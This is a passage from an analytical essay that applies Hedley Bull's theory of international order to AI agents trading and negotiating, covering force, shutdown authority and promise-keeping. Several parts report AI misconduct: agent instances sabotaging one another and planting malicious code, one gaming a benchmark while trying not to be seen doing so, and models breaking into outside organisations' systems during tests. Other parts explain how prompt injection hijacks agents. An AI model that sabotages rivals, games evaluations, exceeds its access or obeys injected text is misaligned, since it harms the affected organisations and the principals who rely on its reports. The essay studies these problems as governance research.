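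A member of a society also needs something to lose. In the conference talk *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, Bryson reserves rights and obligations for entities that are unique and vulnerable and can know and carry out the law. Most people and many companies qualify, but shell companies don't, and an algorithmic corporation with an empty bank account would closely resemble a shell company.

The choice of boundary may change how agents behave. According to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), Douglas and colleagues showed that the way an AI's identity is framed can influence its behaviour and its reports about itself. If Hale's instructions described each instance as part of one continuing purchasing agent, bound by earlier instances' agreements, Thursday's instance might be more likely to deliver the oak.

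### Whether agents live in anarchy

If the members of the society are the agents' principals, the society is hardly anarchic. Lee and colleagues, for example, regard trading programs as a society of firms, and firms live under governments. If the members are the agents themselves, a government made up entirely of humans can still govern them. Agents differ greatly from states in this respect, because there is nobody outside humanity to govern states.

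Martin Wight described a comparable arrangement among states, which he called a suzerain system. One power stands permanently above the rest, as the Chinese emperor stood above the rulers who sent him tribute. In an ordinary system of states, one power may dominate for a while, but others can challenge and replace it. Bull did not count a suzerain system as a system of sovereign states, because only the suzerain is sovereign.

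Agents on a single platform are in something like a suzerain system. They may bargain among themselves as they please, but the owner sets the terms and no agent can take the owner's place. The owner has even more power over them than the Chinese emperor had over Korea, because it can eliminate an agent by closing its account. Such agents may still need Bull's three rules, but unlike sovereign states, they don't have to uphold those rules without a government.

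No such owner exists across platforms and borders. *AgentCity* (2026) argues that no single party has the authority or the ability to impose rules on agents from different jurisdictions. This argument supports the paper's own proposal for governing those agents, so it may exaggerate the problem.

AI agents that trade across borders are still subject to law, but enforcing it can cost more than a small transaction is worth. Suppose a buyer's agent in Lisbon pays a seller's agent in Seoul €60 for a camera lens that never arrives. Portugal and South Korea both have courts, but nobody will hire lawyers in two countries over €60, so the agents are more or less in anarchy. If a large sum were at stake, they would be under several suzerains, each supreme in its own territory and none above the others.

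A few agents may be escaping even their owners' control. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) calls an agent "sovereign" if it runs on a blockchain and on sealed hardware where it generates its own secret keys. Nobody, including the person who deployed it, can extract the keys, inspect the agent's state or sign in its place. Spore.fun, launched in 2024, runs agents that hold their own wallets, issue digital tokens to pay their costs, and breed successors. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) think agents may soon be able to sustain and extend their own operation without human involvement.

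These agents still depend on computers whose owners can switch them off. Dependence alone doesn't rule out sovereignty. Bryson treats autonomy as a matter of degree and points out that no nation is fully autonomous, because other nations affect its costs and its access to resources. By that measure, an agent on Spore.fun is more autonomous than a shopping assistant but far less autonomous than even a small state like Luxembourg.

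### Whether a program can regard itself as bound

Bull's definition of a society requires members who regard themselves as bound by common rules. It is unclear what this means for a program, and it is not very clear for a state either, since a state has no mind. The reviewer for E-International Relations writes that the early members of Bull's school used "the state" as shorthand for institutions in which people thought and worked, and were more interested in statesmen. On that reading, France regards itself as bound by a treaty if its officials consult the treaty before they act, complain when others break it, and make excuses when they break it themselves.

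An agent could, for example, refuse an instruction because of an earlier agreement or object when another agent withholds payment. Its words would be weak evidence that it accepts a norm, because models are trained on many contracts and apologies and can imitate both. Its conduct would be better evidence, especially when a breach would benefit its principal and go undetected.

Bryson would reject the comparison. Bryson defines responsibility as something a society's moral agents assign to one another to uphold that society. This implies that they are peers, and robots are not peers. They are products of companies, which often use AI to blur who is accountable. Arbel and colleagues, by contrast, want the law to give AIs duties and penalties of their own, for practical reasons that don't depend on whether AIs are conscious. They expect a competent agent to avoid whatever leads to a fine if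 the fine would set back its goal.

Arbel and colleagues also want an identifiable human owner behind every algorithmic corporation, so the disagreement is mainly about whether penalizing the agent would achieve anything that penalizing its owner would not. That depends on whether agents have goals stable enough for losing money to change their plans, which experiments could test.

A stricter view is that something can have duties only if it can examine and revise the reasons it acts on. Otherwise, whoever built it is responsible for its failures. Current models can weigh an instruction against a rule and refuse the instruction, but they don't choose their training. People don't choose their upbringing either, but few would accept that as an excuse for breaking a promise.

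The looser sense is probably enough for Bull's purposes. He wanted to understand why states mostly keep rules that no government enforces. For that, it helps to know whether a rule enters into a member's decisions, and a rule can enter into a program's decisions whether or not the program has any inner experience of obligation.

### A common culture

Bull also compared states with peoples who had no government, such as the Nuer of southern Sudan as anthropologists described them. When a man killed someone from another family, no court tried him. The dead man's relatives took revenge or accepted cattle as compensation. Bull saw the resemblance to states, which also have to enforce their own rights, but he noted that these peoples had a common culture, including religious beliefs that supported the rules, while the states of his time came from many cultures. AI agents may be closer to the Nuer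 in this respect, because different companies train their models on similar data, which includes a great deal of writing about contracts, theft and fair play.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether instances of a language model can settle on a convention with nobody in charge. Groups of 24 instances of the same model played a naming game. In each turn, two random instances each picked a letter from the same list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each instance could see its own last five turns, but the instructions did not mention a wider group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group settled on one letter by the fifteenth round. The oldest model took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

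Some letters won more often than others, even where single instances had shown no preference. In a version with only the letters Q and M, instances of Meta's Llama 3.1 chose M 51 per cent of the time on their first turn, which is close to chance. The preference for M emerged during play, so testing only first choices would not have revealed it. Instances that had tried M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M in 85 per cent of cases, while those that had tried Q and then M, and failed both times, went back to Q in only 45 per cent.

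The researchers then added instances that always used the other letter. In a similar experiment with people, about a quarter of the group had to do this before everyone else switched. Among the models, the share needed ranged from 2 per cent, which was one instance in a group of 48, to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter.

Each group consisted of instances of one model, so the experiment does not show whether agents from different companies have enough in common to do the same. Lee and colleagues also think these instances lacked the separate objectives that members of a society need.

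Critics objected that nobody could tell the results apart from data leakage, in which models reproduce material about the game from their training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and the other researchers answered that they had deliberately used a standard game, and pointed to the collective biases and tipping points they had found. The objection weakens the comparison with the Nuer less, because the Nuer also learned their customs before they needed them. If agents agree because they were all trained on accounts of how groups come to agree, that training gives them a kind of common culture, though it may fail them in situations nobody has written about.

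A letter is also easy to agree on, because no instance could gain by breaking the convention and failing to match its partner. Hale's agent, by contrast, had an incentive to break its agreement because it had a better offer for the oak.

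## Restraint on force: what counts as violence between programs

Bull's first rule restrains violence that ends in death or bodily harm. Programs have no bodies, so the rule can apply to AI agents only if they can do something to one another that matters in a similar way. One example might be trapping, which Lucas's tortoises could do to one another although they could not injure one another.

By analogy, a program uses force when, without authority, it disables, alters or takes control of another agent or its means of acting. Suppose Moran's purchasing agent wants to keep Hale's agent out of a timber auction. It could disable Hale's agent by ending the program or locking its account. It could alter the agent's stored notes so that they show no need for oak, or take control of the agent and make it bid for Moran. It could also cut off the agent's means of acting, such as its connection to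 the auction. Bull did not propose this definition, so it must be tested against cases.

The harm usually falls on the principal. If Hale's agent goes offline in the middle of the auction, Hale loses the oak, and perhaps the customer who was waiting for a table. An altered agent may corrupt its principal's data, and a captured one may spend its principal's money. The rule doesn't depend on whether the agent itself loses anything, which is unclear. States similarly treat an attack on an ambassador as an offence against the government that sent him.

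But an act isn't force just because it harms a principal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users everyday tasks that involved sharing a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests. If an agent drops someone else's curry from the group order, that person goes hungry, but their agent still works and can order the curry again.

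The definition also leaves out intent, which criminal law usually includes. The security expert Marcus Hutchins points out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking a website is a crime only if you do it knowingly, and that the law on hacking by AI is still unclear. For a rule between agents, it seems better to define a breach by what the attacker did and consider what it knew when deciding on a penalty, since Hale needs a working agent back whether or not the attacker understood what it was doing.

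### Hard cases

Outbidding a rival is not force. If Moran's agent offers more for the oak, Hale's agent loses this auction but can bid in the next one. Refusing to deal isn't force either, although a payment company that closes an agent's account may stop it as effectively as a virus would. The company is withdrawing its own service, which it has the authority to do, while a virus interferes with somebody else's property. If the company is treating the agent's owner unfairly, the complaint is about monopoly or breach of contract.

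Flooding a shared service is harder to classify, because it can disable everyone who uses the service even if nobody intends that. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes agents that had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They quickly set up background programs that repeated their requests 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

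This looks more like overgrazing a common pasture than like assault. Yet an agent trying to shut out a rival could send the same requests. The service's owner can avoid guessing at motives by publishing a limit of, say, one request a minute. An agent that exceeds the limit is acting without authority, and if it blocks the others, the definition covers its conduct.

Deleting an instance that its owner can restore is still force, but often a mild form. The owner loses some time and whatever the agent recorded after the last backup. Killing is the worst violence among humans partly because it can't be reversed. For agents, being secretly altered may be worse than being deleted. Hale's staff would notice within hours that their agent was gone, but an agent with altered notes would keep buying the wrong wood, and every new backup would include the altered notes.

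Self-defence is the hardest case. In 2025, researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, imagined two states using AI agents to attack and defend computer networks. The defending agent might learn that striking back, or "active defence", protects its network better than passive defence. The attacking agent would learn to be more aggressive too, and the two could escalate into cyberattacks with real-world effects.

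Human law permits self-defence because the police may come too late and an injured body may not heal. An agent usually has safer options, such as blocking the sender, saving its work, disconnecting, and alerting its principal. This argues for a narrow right of self-defence, under which an agent may shut an attacker out of its own systems but may not attack the attacker's systems. Striking back also risks hitting the wrong party, because a program's origin is easy to disguise.

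### Who may use force

An agent's operator (the principal, or the company that runs the agent for the principal) can shut it down with the same command an attacker would use. The only difference is that the operator has the authority to do so. Societies decide who may use force as well as limiting it. Bull made a similar point about war. He wrote that killing in war differs from murder in its official character, because the soldier acts for a political unit that bears the responsibility.

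A population of agents needs to settle the same thing. A reasonable arrangement would be:

- An operator may stop or change its own agent at any time.
- A platform may suspend an agent's account on the platform, but may not interfere with the computer where the agent runs.
- A court may order an operator or a platform to act.
- No agent may disable another on its own initiative. Someone with authority can delegate it in advance, however. A hospital could let a security program disconnect any agent on the hospital's network.

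An agent that resists shutdown by its operator therefore can't plead self-defence. If it disables the operator's controls, it is the one using force, and so is any agent that helps it. This holds even if the operator is unwise or the shutdown is unjustified. Similarly, a driver who thinks a police officer is wrong to stop the car can complain afterwards, but can't use force against the officer.

If the principal and the company disagree about whether to stop an agent, either should be able to stop it alone, because a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a delayed one. One exception is an agent halfway through moving money between two accounts, which may need a moment to finish or reverse the transfer.

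Someone who thinks agents have interests of their own might want limits on operators' authority, as citizens want limits on the police, but somebody would still have to hold that authority. The "sovereign" agents on sealed hardware are a problem because if one attacks somebody, the owner of the computer may be the only person who can stop it.

### Messages that take over their readers

People can usually tell a conversation from an assault, but the difference is less clear for agents built on language models. A model receives its principal's instructions, a web page and a rival's offer in the same stream of text, and Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, note that it cannot reliably tell instructions from data. If a seller's offer tells the buyer's agent to ignore its budget, the agent may do so.

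Computer scientists call this prompt injection. It fits the definition of force because it takes control of an agent, even though the attacker only sends a message that the agent was supposed to read. Developers train models to resist it, but they can't guarantee that the training will work. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a study in which attacks got past 12 recent defences against prompt injection and similar tricks, beating most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time. The designers of most of these defences had reported almost no successful attacks.

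A message can also make the agent that reads it pass it on. Researchers have studied such self-perpetuating prompt injections since at least 2024, according to *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026). Harmful ideas can also spread without an attacker when agents pick them up from one another. One team Anderson cites found this risk easy to mitigate at present, but Anderson suspects that the ideas that would really spread are hard to simulate. Another team studied subliminal associations, which would be much harder to filter out.

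A message can influence an agent without attacking it. Moran's agent might truthfully tell Hale's that the price of oak is about to fall, to get a quick sale, and Hale's agent can weigh this information on Hale's behalf. A message becomes force when it works by getting the agent to follow the sender's orders as though they came from its principal. A lie about how much oak Moran needs is somewhere in between, but it is better called fraud because Hale's agent is still working for Hale. Some cases will remain unclear, such as an agent that abandons its task because fifty others urge it to.

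Bull remarked that even hostile states take it for granted that they will not kill one another's envoys, since killing them would make communication impossible. His rule protects the messenger from the recipient. Between agents, the recipient is usually the one in danger, because an email can take over the agent that reads it. Envoys also had obligations, and these are the closer parallel. When the Spanish ambassador, Bernardino de Mendoza, plotted against Elizabeth I, England expelled him in 1584 but did not execute him.

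Under the equivalent norm for agents, the recipient would not attack an agent that came to negotiate, and the visitor would not try to command the recipient. If nobody expected visitors to comply, cautious principals would let their agents read only fixed forms with spaces for a price, a quantity and a date. An agent could buy oak with such a form, but could hardly use it to explain that half the planks have warped and ask what the other side would accept instead.

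### The turf war

Anthropic tested what agents do when their goals conflict and they can use force, in an experiment inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use. Three instances of one model each had a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer, and a fourth virtual machine held the working part of a program written in Python. Anthropic told each instance to rewrite that software in a different programming language, but did not tell it about the other two. At most one could succeed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for four hours each time.

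All the models quickly mistook the others' work for deliberate obstruction, and began to sabotage it while protecting their own. Instances disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down whatever the others were running. They also planted harmful code disguised as a rival's work. No instance had set out to obstruct anyone, so much of this was mistaken self-defence, which is another reason to keep the right of self-defence narrow.

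Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds. A run ended by force if one instance locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The remaining runs never settled. The newer models made peace far more often:

- With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the older models, most runs ended by force or never settled.
- With Opus 4.8 and an early version of Mythos called Mythos Preview, most runs settled within two hours.
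- With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce.

These figures measure how the conflict ended, and a run that ended in a truce could still include plenty of force. In some runs with the two Mythos models, one instance locked the others out, then reversed the lockout and made peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better and can take forceful action more quickly. In many of the successful runs, the instances apologised in writing, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. One instance of Opus 4.8 admitted that it had "behaved badly" by running a hidden program.

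The experiment also shows why access differs from authority. An instance of Mythos Preview noted that it had the administrator's power to lock the others out, but called the idea "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". Nobody had authorised it to lock anyone out. If we counted everything a computer permits as authorised, we would find hardly any force in the experiment.

In several runs, instances of Mythos 5 proposed and held a tournament to compare how well the software performed in each language. The instance assigned to Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust. In its reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the instances assigned to Go and TypeScript gracefully handed over the software.

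This is much better than sabotage, and it resembles what Bull meant by order. The agents found a procedure, followed it, and accepted the result without anyone forcing them. But the losers abandoned their users' instructions because they lost a contest the users had never agreed to. Diplomats who settle a border dispute normally have to bring the treaty home for approval. The instances that stopped and asked for a human served their users better.

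The turf war is a poor basis for a forecast. The three instances in each run shared a model, and Anthropic expects agents with different backgrounds to behave in more varied ways. Few firms would give rivals' agents administrator access to the same machine. A one-sentence instruction forbidding sabotage might also have prevented most of it, but Anthropic reports no comparison with runs that included one.

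### Attacks on outsiders

Agents have also attacked real systems. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that models under test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests, according to CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* (2026). Anthropic then found a fourth case, which Muncaster reported in September in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026).

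The victims were organisations, not other agents. If agents showed restraint only towards one another, they would treat everyone else as the Greeks treated the Persians. The definition of force should therefore cover anyone's computers, whether or not an agent runs on them. Humans can shut the agents down, and would have good reason to do so if the agents' rule protected only agents.

Newer models seem to show more restraint, though not enough. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in a simulation of an incident involving Mythos 5. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates Anthropic called concerning. They took these actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. They might behave better in a situation they believed to be real, but an agent can mistake a real situation for a simulated one.

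### Whether agents need the rule

The condition behind Bull's first rule holds for agents because others can stop them from carrying out their tasks, not because they have vulnerable bodies. Backups make a typical attack on an agent less serious than a typical stabbing, but an agent can attack a thousand others before a person could attack one.

A breach of the rule on force is unauthorised interference with another party's agent or equipment, including interference by message. This definition benefits some parties, as one would expect from the Marxist objection to Bull. It especially benefits platforms, which can exclude an agent from their own service without breaking the rule, even if its owner's business depends on that service. People who think this gives platforms too much power need a separate rule about access.

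If nobody expected restraint, agents would spend much of their effort on defence, as Hobbes thought people without a government would. This happened on a small scale in the turf war, where instances with software to rewrite wrote programs to shut one another down. One instance predicted an endless struggle that would leave the software unusable for everyone. Principals could respond by keeping their agents away from strangers' agents, which would be safe but would lose most of the benefit of having them deal with one another.

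Design can prevent more violence between programs than it can between humans. If each instance in the turf war had been given its own copy of the software, sabotage would have been pointless, although someone would still have had to choose which version to use. Hyland-Wood and colleagues eliminated violence from a simulated town of agents by checking every action against shared rules before it took effect.

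Messages are harder to handle, because an agent that trades with strangers has to read what they send. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe two approaches. One is Meta's "Rule of Two", which lets an unsupervised agent do at most two of three things in any one session: use private data, read untrusted content, and take actions that change something. Hale's purchasing agent has to read untrusted offers, and it can hardly bargain without knowing Hale's budget, so under this rule a person would have to approve each purchase.

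The other approach, a system called CaMeL, works out what the agent will do from the principal's request alone, so that nothing the agent reads later can change it. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of a standard set of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an agent with no defence. That is a small loss for an agent ordering office paper from a catalogue, but the loss would probably be larger in a negotiation, where a good agent changes its plans because of what the other side tells it. The other side can also mislead such an agent into changing its plans, so its principal still has to rely partly on the restraint of whoever is writing to it.

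## Keeping agreements: promises between agents that can be copied or replaced

Bull thought states can cooperate only by making agreements, and that agreements are useful only if everyone presumes the parties will keep them. This presumption allows for exceptions. Governments have broken many treaties, but they keep signing new ones because the other side usually does roughly what it agreed to do.

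Agents depend on the presumption that agreements will be kept whenever one side has to act before the other. After Hale's agent agrees on Monday to deliver oak on Friday, Moran turns away other sellers, books a lorry and promises a customer a table. Moran would do none of this if an agent's acceptance didn't help predict what would arrive.

Bull noted that the basic rule leaves several questions open among states. Does a treaty still hold when circumstances change, and who decides whether they have changed? Does it hold if one side signed under threat? Does a new government inherit the old one's treaties? Much the same questions arise for AI agents, because their instructions can change, other parties can manipulate them, and their owners can replace the model in the middle of a contract.

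### When an agent may break its word

Suppose the price of oak jumps on Thursday and Hale tells its agent to sell to the highest bidder. This changes nearly everything for the agent, which has little besides its instructions to guide it, but the only change for Moran is that Hale would now prefer not to deliver.

The theory of sovereignty raised the same difficulty. The sixteenth-century French jurist Jean Bodin held that nobody can bind himself through his own laws. Wehberg (1959), in *Pacta Sunt Servanda*, remarks that one could easily conclude from this that states needn't keep agreements that no longer serve them, but denies that a state may end or alter a treaty on its own. The two positions are compatible because a treaty, unlike a sovereign's own laws, is a commitment to someone else. Hale's instructions are like Bodin's laws in that Hale can rewrite them whenever it likes, but if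 the new ones rule out keeping Monday's promise, Hale owes Moran compensation. A fire in Hale's warehouse would be a better excuse, and contract law already has rules for that.

For centuries lawyers accepted peace treaties imposed by the victor, since few wars could have ended otherwise. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) made a treaty void if one side obtained it by the unlawful threat or use of force. If Moran's offer contains hidden text that makes Hale's agent sell the oak for one euro, that agreement should also be void, because enforcing either agreement would reward an attack.

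The case is harder if a stranger planted the text on a website about timber prices, and Hale's agent read it and sold to Moran at half price. Moran did nothing wrong and may have already resold the oak, so an innocent party has to bear the loss. It should probably be Hale, who chose the agent and is the only one who can protect it, unless the price was so low that Moran should have been suspicious.

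Revolutionary governments have sometimes rejected the old regime's obligations. The Bolsheviks cancelled the tsar's foreign debts in 1918, and the creditor governments objected for decades. If Hale moves its agent to a new model on Wednesday, Monday's agreement survives as long as the deployed agent counts as the party and keeps its records outside the model. The new model may still interpret those records differently. If the two agents agreed on "dry" oak, the old model may have meant a moisture content of 8 per cent, and the new one may accept 15. A good reputation also becomes less informative, because a different model earned it. A marketplace could reduce this problem by showing when an agent last changed models.

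### Authority to bind a principal

States seldom argue about whether the person who signed a treaty had the authority to sign it. Under the Vienna Convention, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can commit the state without proving their authority. Other negotiators carry a document called full powers. AI agents have no generally accepted equivalent.

For human agents, English and American courts distinguish actual authority, which is what the principal permitted, from apparent authority, which is what the principal led the other side to believe. Suppose Hale has privately told its agent not to make any sale above €5,000, and the agent sells Moran €8,000 worth of oak. The agent had no actual authority for the sale, but it may have had apparent authority. Apparent authority seems the better test for AI agents. Models sometimes fail to follow instructions, and if only actual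 authority counted, Hale could escape any deal it regretted by producing a secret limit afterwards. Hale could protect itself by publishing a signed statement of the limit for other agents to check before they rely on a deal.

The largest trial of agents that could commit real people was probably Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy and how to bargain. The answers became instructions for each person's agent, which had $100 to spend. For a week the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office's messaging system without going back to their owners for approval. They made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, across more than 500 listed items. The employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

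One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had authority to buy the snowboard but didn't know he had one. Another employee told her agent it could buy itself a gift for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. A third agent, while arranging for somebody to spend a day with a colleague's dog, said it had just moved into a new place. That invention did no harm, but an invented detail about a bicycle's brakes would give the buyer good grounds to cancel.

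Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which it gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, without telling them. The same broken folding bike, with the same seller and buyer, went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. On average, Opus sold items for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought them for $2.45 less, in markets where the median price was $12. The people with Haiku didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. A rule that agreements must be kept would therefore hold people to bad deals that they believe are fair. People also differ in bargaining skill, and courts don't normally cancel a sale for that reason.

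Project Deal is good evidence that agents can reach agreements, but not that anyone would keep them, because the participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and their employer ran the exchange and supplied the money.

Anthropic overstates the gap when it writes that the legal frameworks for models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, already allows two programs to form a contract that no person has reviewed. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. But little law yet covers an agent that exceeds a hidden limit or that a stranger has manipulated.

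### Cheats who return under a new name

Most small promises never reach a court. People keep them partly because they want to deal with the same person again, and a simple calculation shows when that motive is enough.

Suppose two agents deal with each other repeatedly, and in every round each agent chooses whether to keep its promise or cheat. If both keep their promises, they get 3 points each, and if both cheat, they get 1 each. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Game theorists call a single round the prisoner's dilemma. In that round, an agent scores more by cheating whatever the other does, but both score less if they both cheat than if they both keep their promises.

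The discount factor, *d*, is what a point in the next round is worth now. It is lower if the agent is impatient or if the two may never meet again. Suppose that after one agent cheats, the two never cooperate again:

- Always keeping the promise is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*).
- Cheating now is worth 5 + *d* + *d*² and so on, which adds up to 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

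Keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it when *d* is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. If *d* is 0.9, keeping it is worth 30 points and breaking it is worth 14.

Now suppose the cheat can return in the next round under a new name, at a cost of *k*, and strangers trust it again. It gains 2 points today and loses only *k* tomorrow, so promises hold only if *d* times *k* is at least 2. With *d* at 0.9, a new name has to cost about 2.2 points. If new names are free, cheating once is worth 32 points against 30 for honesty, and the agent can do it again in every round. Patience no longer protects anyone, because even an agent that valued the future as much as the present would cheat if a name cost less than 2. (The first condition still applies as well, since a cheat can also keep its old name.)

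Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem among people on auction sites and support forums. They found that much cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment at first. In the example above, a newcomer who lets an established agent cheat it once gets 0 points instead of 3. That loss is more than 2.2 points, so a cheat would rather keep its old name. But honest newcomers must accept the same loss, and the two agents together earn 5 points in that round instead of 6.

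Distrusting newcomers only when somebody has cheated recently would be better than always distrusting them, but it fails in a large population because somebody always has, if only by mistake. Friedman and Resnick proved that when participants can change names freely and occasionally make mistakes, no arrangement supports significantly more cooperation than distrusting all newcomers. This would affect software agents more than people, since their owners create new ones all the time.

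A marketplace could instead charge an entry fee for each new name. Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter the rich may exclude the poor, and a bank's agent and a student's agent could easily be in the same market. The fee also has to rise with the value of the sales. An agent could behave well in fifty small sales and then cheat in one a hundred times larger, and the fee would have to be a hundred times higher to deter it.

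A deposit handles both problems better. It can increase with the size of the deal, and an honest agent gets it back, though a poor principal may still struggle to raise the money. But Friedman and Resnick note that a deposit requires some authority to decide who forfeits it, which a fee does not.

They prefer to make names impossible to replace. An intermediary checks a person's identity and certifies one pseudonym for them in each market. A cryptographic technique lets it do this without seeing the pseudonym, much as someone could sign the outside of a sealed envelope and have carbon paper inside copy the signature onto the letter. Other traders learn that the pseudonym is the only one its owner can have in that market, but not who the owner is.

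For AI agents, the certificate would have to belong to the principal, because a program can copy itself and request another certificate. A firm with fifty agents could run them all under one certificate and one record. It could also register a subsidiary to get a second certificate, so the scheme would be only as reliable as the company register.

Individual principals can't set up such a scheme alone. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues' summary, Chan and colleagues argue in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) that aligning an agent with its owner cannot reassure the other parties it deals with, and that shared infrastructure outside any one agent has to mediate. A guarantee that Hale's agent is loyal to Hale doesn't help Moran, because if the price of oak rises by Thursday, that loyalty gives the agent a reason to break its promise to him.

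### Escrow and self-executing contracts

Software can sometimes remove the opportunity to cheat. In escrow, a third party holds what one side owes until the other side has done its part. The buyer's agent in Lisbon could have paid its €60 to an escrow service, which would have paid the seller in Seoul only after a courier confirmed that the lens had arrived.

States occasionally use escrow. In January 1981 the United States moved almost $8 billion of frozen Iranian money into an escrow account at the Bank of England, which released it after Algeria certified that 52 American hostages had left Iran. This took months of negotiation and required a third country that both governments trusted. Software could do the same for a €60 lens in seconds. But the holder has to be honest. Hyland-Wood and colleagues found that a central host protected agents from one another only while the host itself didn't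 cheat.

A self-executing contract replaces the holder with a program that neither side can stop. *Agent TCP/IP* (2025) presents a version for AI agents, in which the terms are code on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can alter. The code pays automatically once its conditions are met. A program can check that a payment or a file has arrived, but it can't easily check that the oak is dry. *Agent TCP/IP* promotes its own system, but it admits that the code can't detect some breaches, and for those it adds a legal agreement that a human court can enforce.

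Automatic execution also makes the earlier excuses harder to use. If someone has manipulated Hale's agent into a sale, a contract that nobody can stop will still complete it. A one-day delay before large payments become final would give Hale time to object, but Hale could also use that time to make up a false objection.

### Programs that read each other's code

Escrow works when there is something to hold. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a way for programs to trust each other in a single encounter with nothing in escrow and no reputation at stake. Each side submits a program to play for it, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, explain his simplest example, CliqueBot. With the payoffs above, it works like this:

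1. Hale and Moran each submit the same program. It keeps its promise if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise it cheats.
2. A computer that both sides trust gives each program the other's code.
3. Each program finds a match and keeps its promise, so both sides get 3.
4. If Moran had submitted a program that always cheats, Hale's program would have noticed the difference and cheated too, and Moran would have got 1. A program that always keeps its promise would have got 0. Moran can't do better than 3, and neither can Hale.

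Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. States can publish their constitutions but can't provide a complete and accurate description of how they will decide.

CliqueBot is fragile, because two copies that differ by one extra space in their code will defect against each other. A later program, DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), can cooperate with programs whose code differs from its own. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and it cooperates only if it finds one. No program can exploit it, as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

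When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, each seems to be waiting for the other. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that the two nevertheless cooperate if the search is long enough. Their argument extends a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Leaving aside the limit on length, it runs as follows:

1. Let X be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy".
2. The code shows that if there is a proof of X, DupocBot will find it and cooperate, which makes X true. The proof system can therefore prove "if X has a proof, then X is true".
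3. Löb's theorem says that a system able to prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.
4. So X has a proof. Both copies find it, and both cooperate.

Language models don't fit this scheme well. A model is a file of billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to prove from them what it will do in a negotiation. Duclaux and colleagues note that outsiders can usually only send questions to a deployed model, or may know little more than which company made it. Hale's and Moran's agents run on the same model, but that wouldn't be enough for CliqueBot because their instructions differ. Neither firm wants to reveal its instructions, and even if Hale did, Moran would need some assurance that Hale's agent was using them.

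Even ordinary programs are hard to analyse from their code. In a 2013 open-source prisoner's dilemma tournament, analysing opponents' code proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026).

Some language models can often predict how a program will behave by reading its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing names, and 84 per cent after they scrambled every name in the code. Newer models would probably do better. But the opponent in this test never reacted to the other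 program's moves, and prediction is harder when two programs read each other's code.

In the same study, instances of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play for them, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and could read the opponent's previous program before writing the next one. Some were told to deceive and wrote feints into their programs, but they didn't score much better than their opponents. This suggests a practical compromise in which a language model negotiates and then commits itself through a short program that the other side can check.

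*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes that language models act as approximate interpreters of each other's policies. This would cover far more situations than formal proofs do, but a model can misread a policy and misjudge which agents to trust. The policy could also contain a prompt injection.

### Mediators, contracts and courts in experiments

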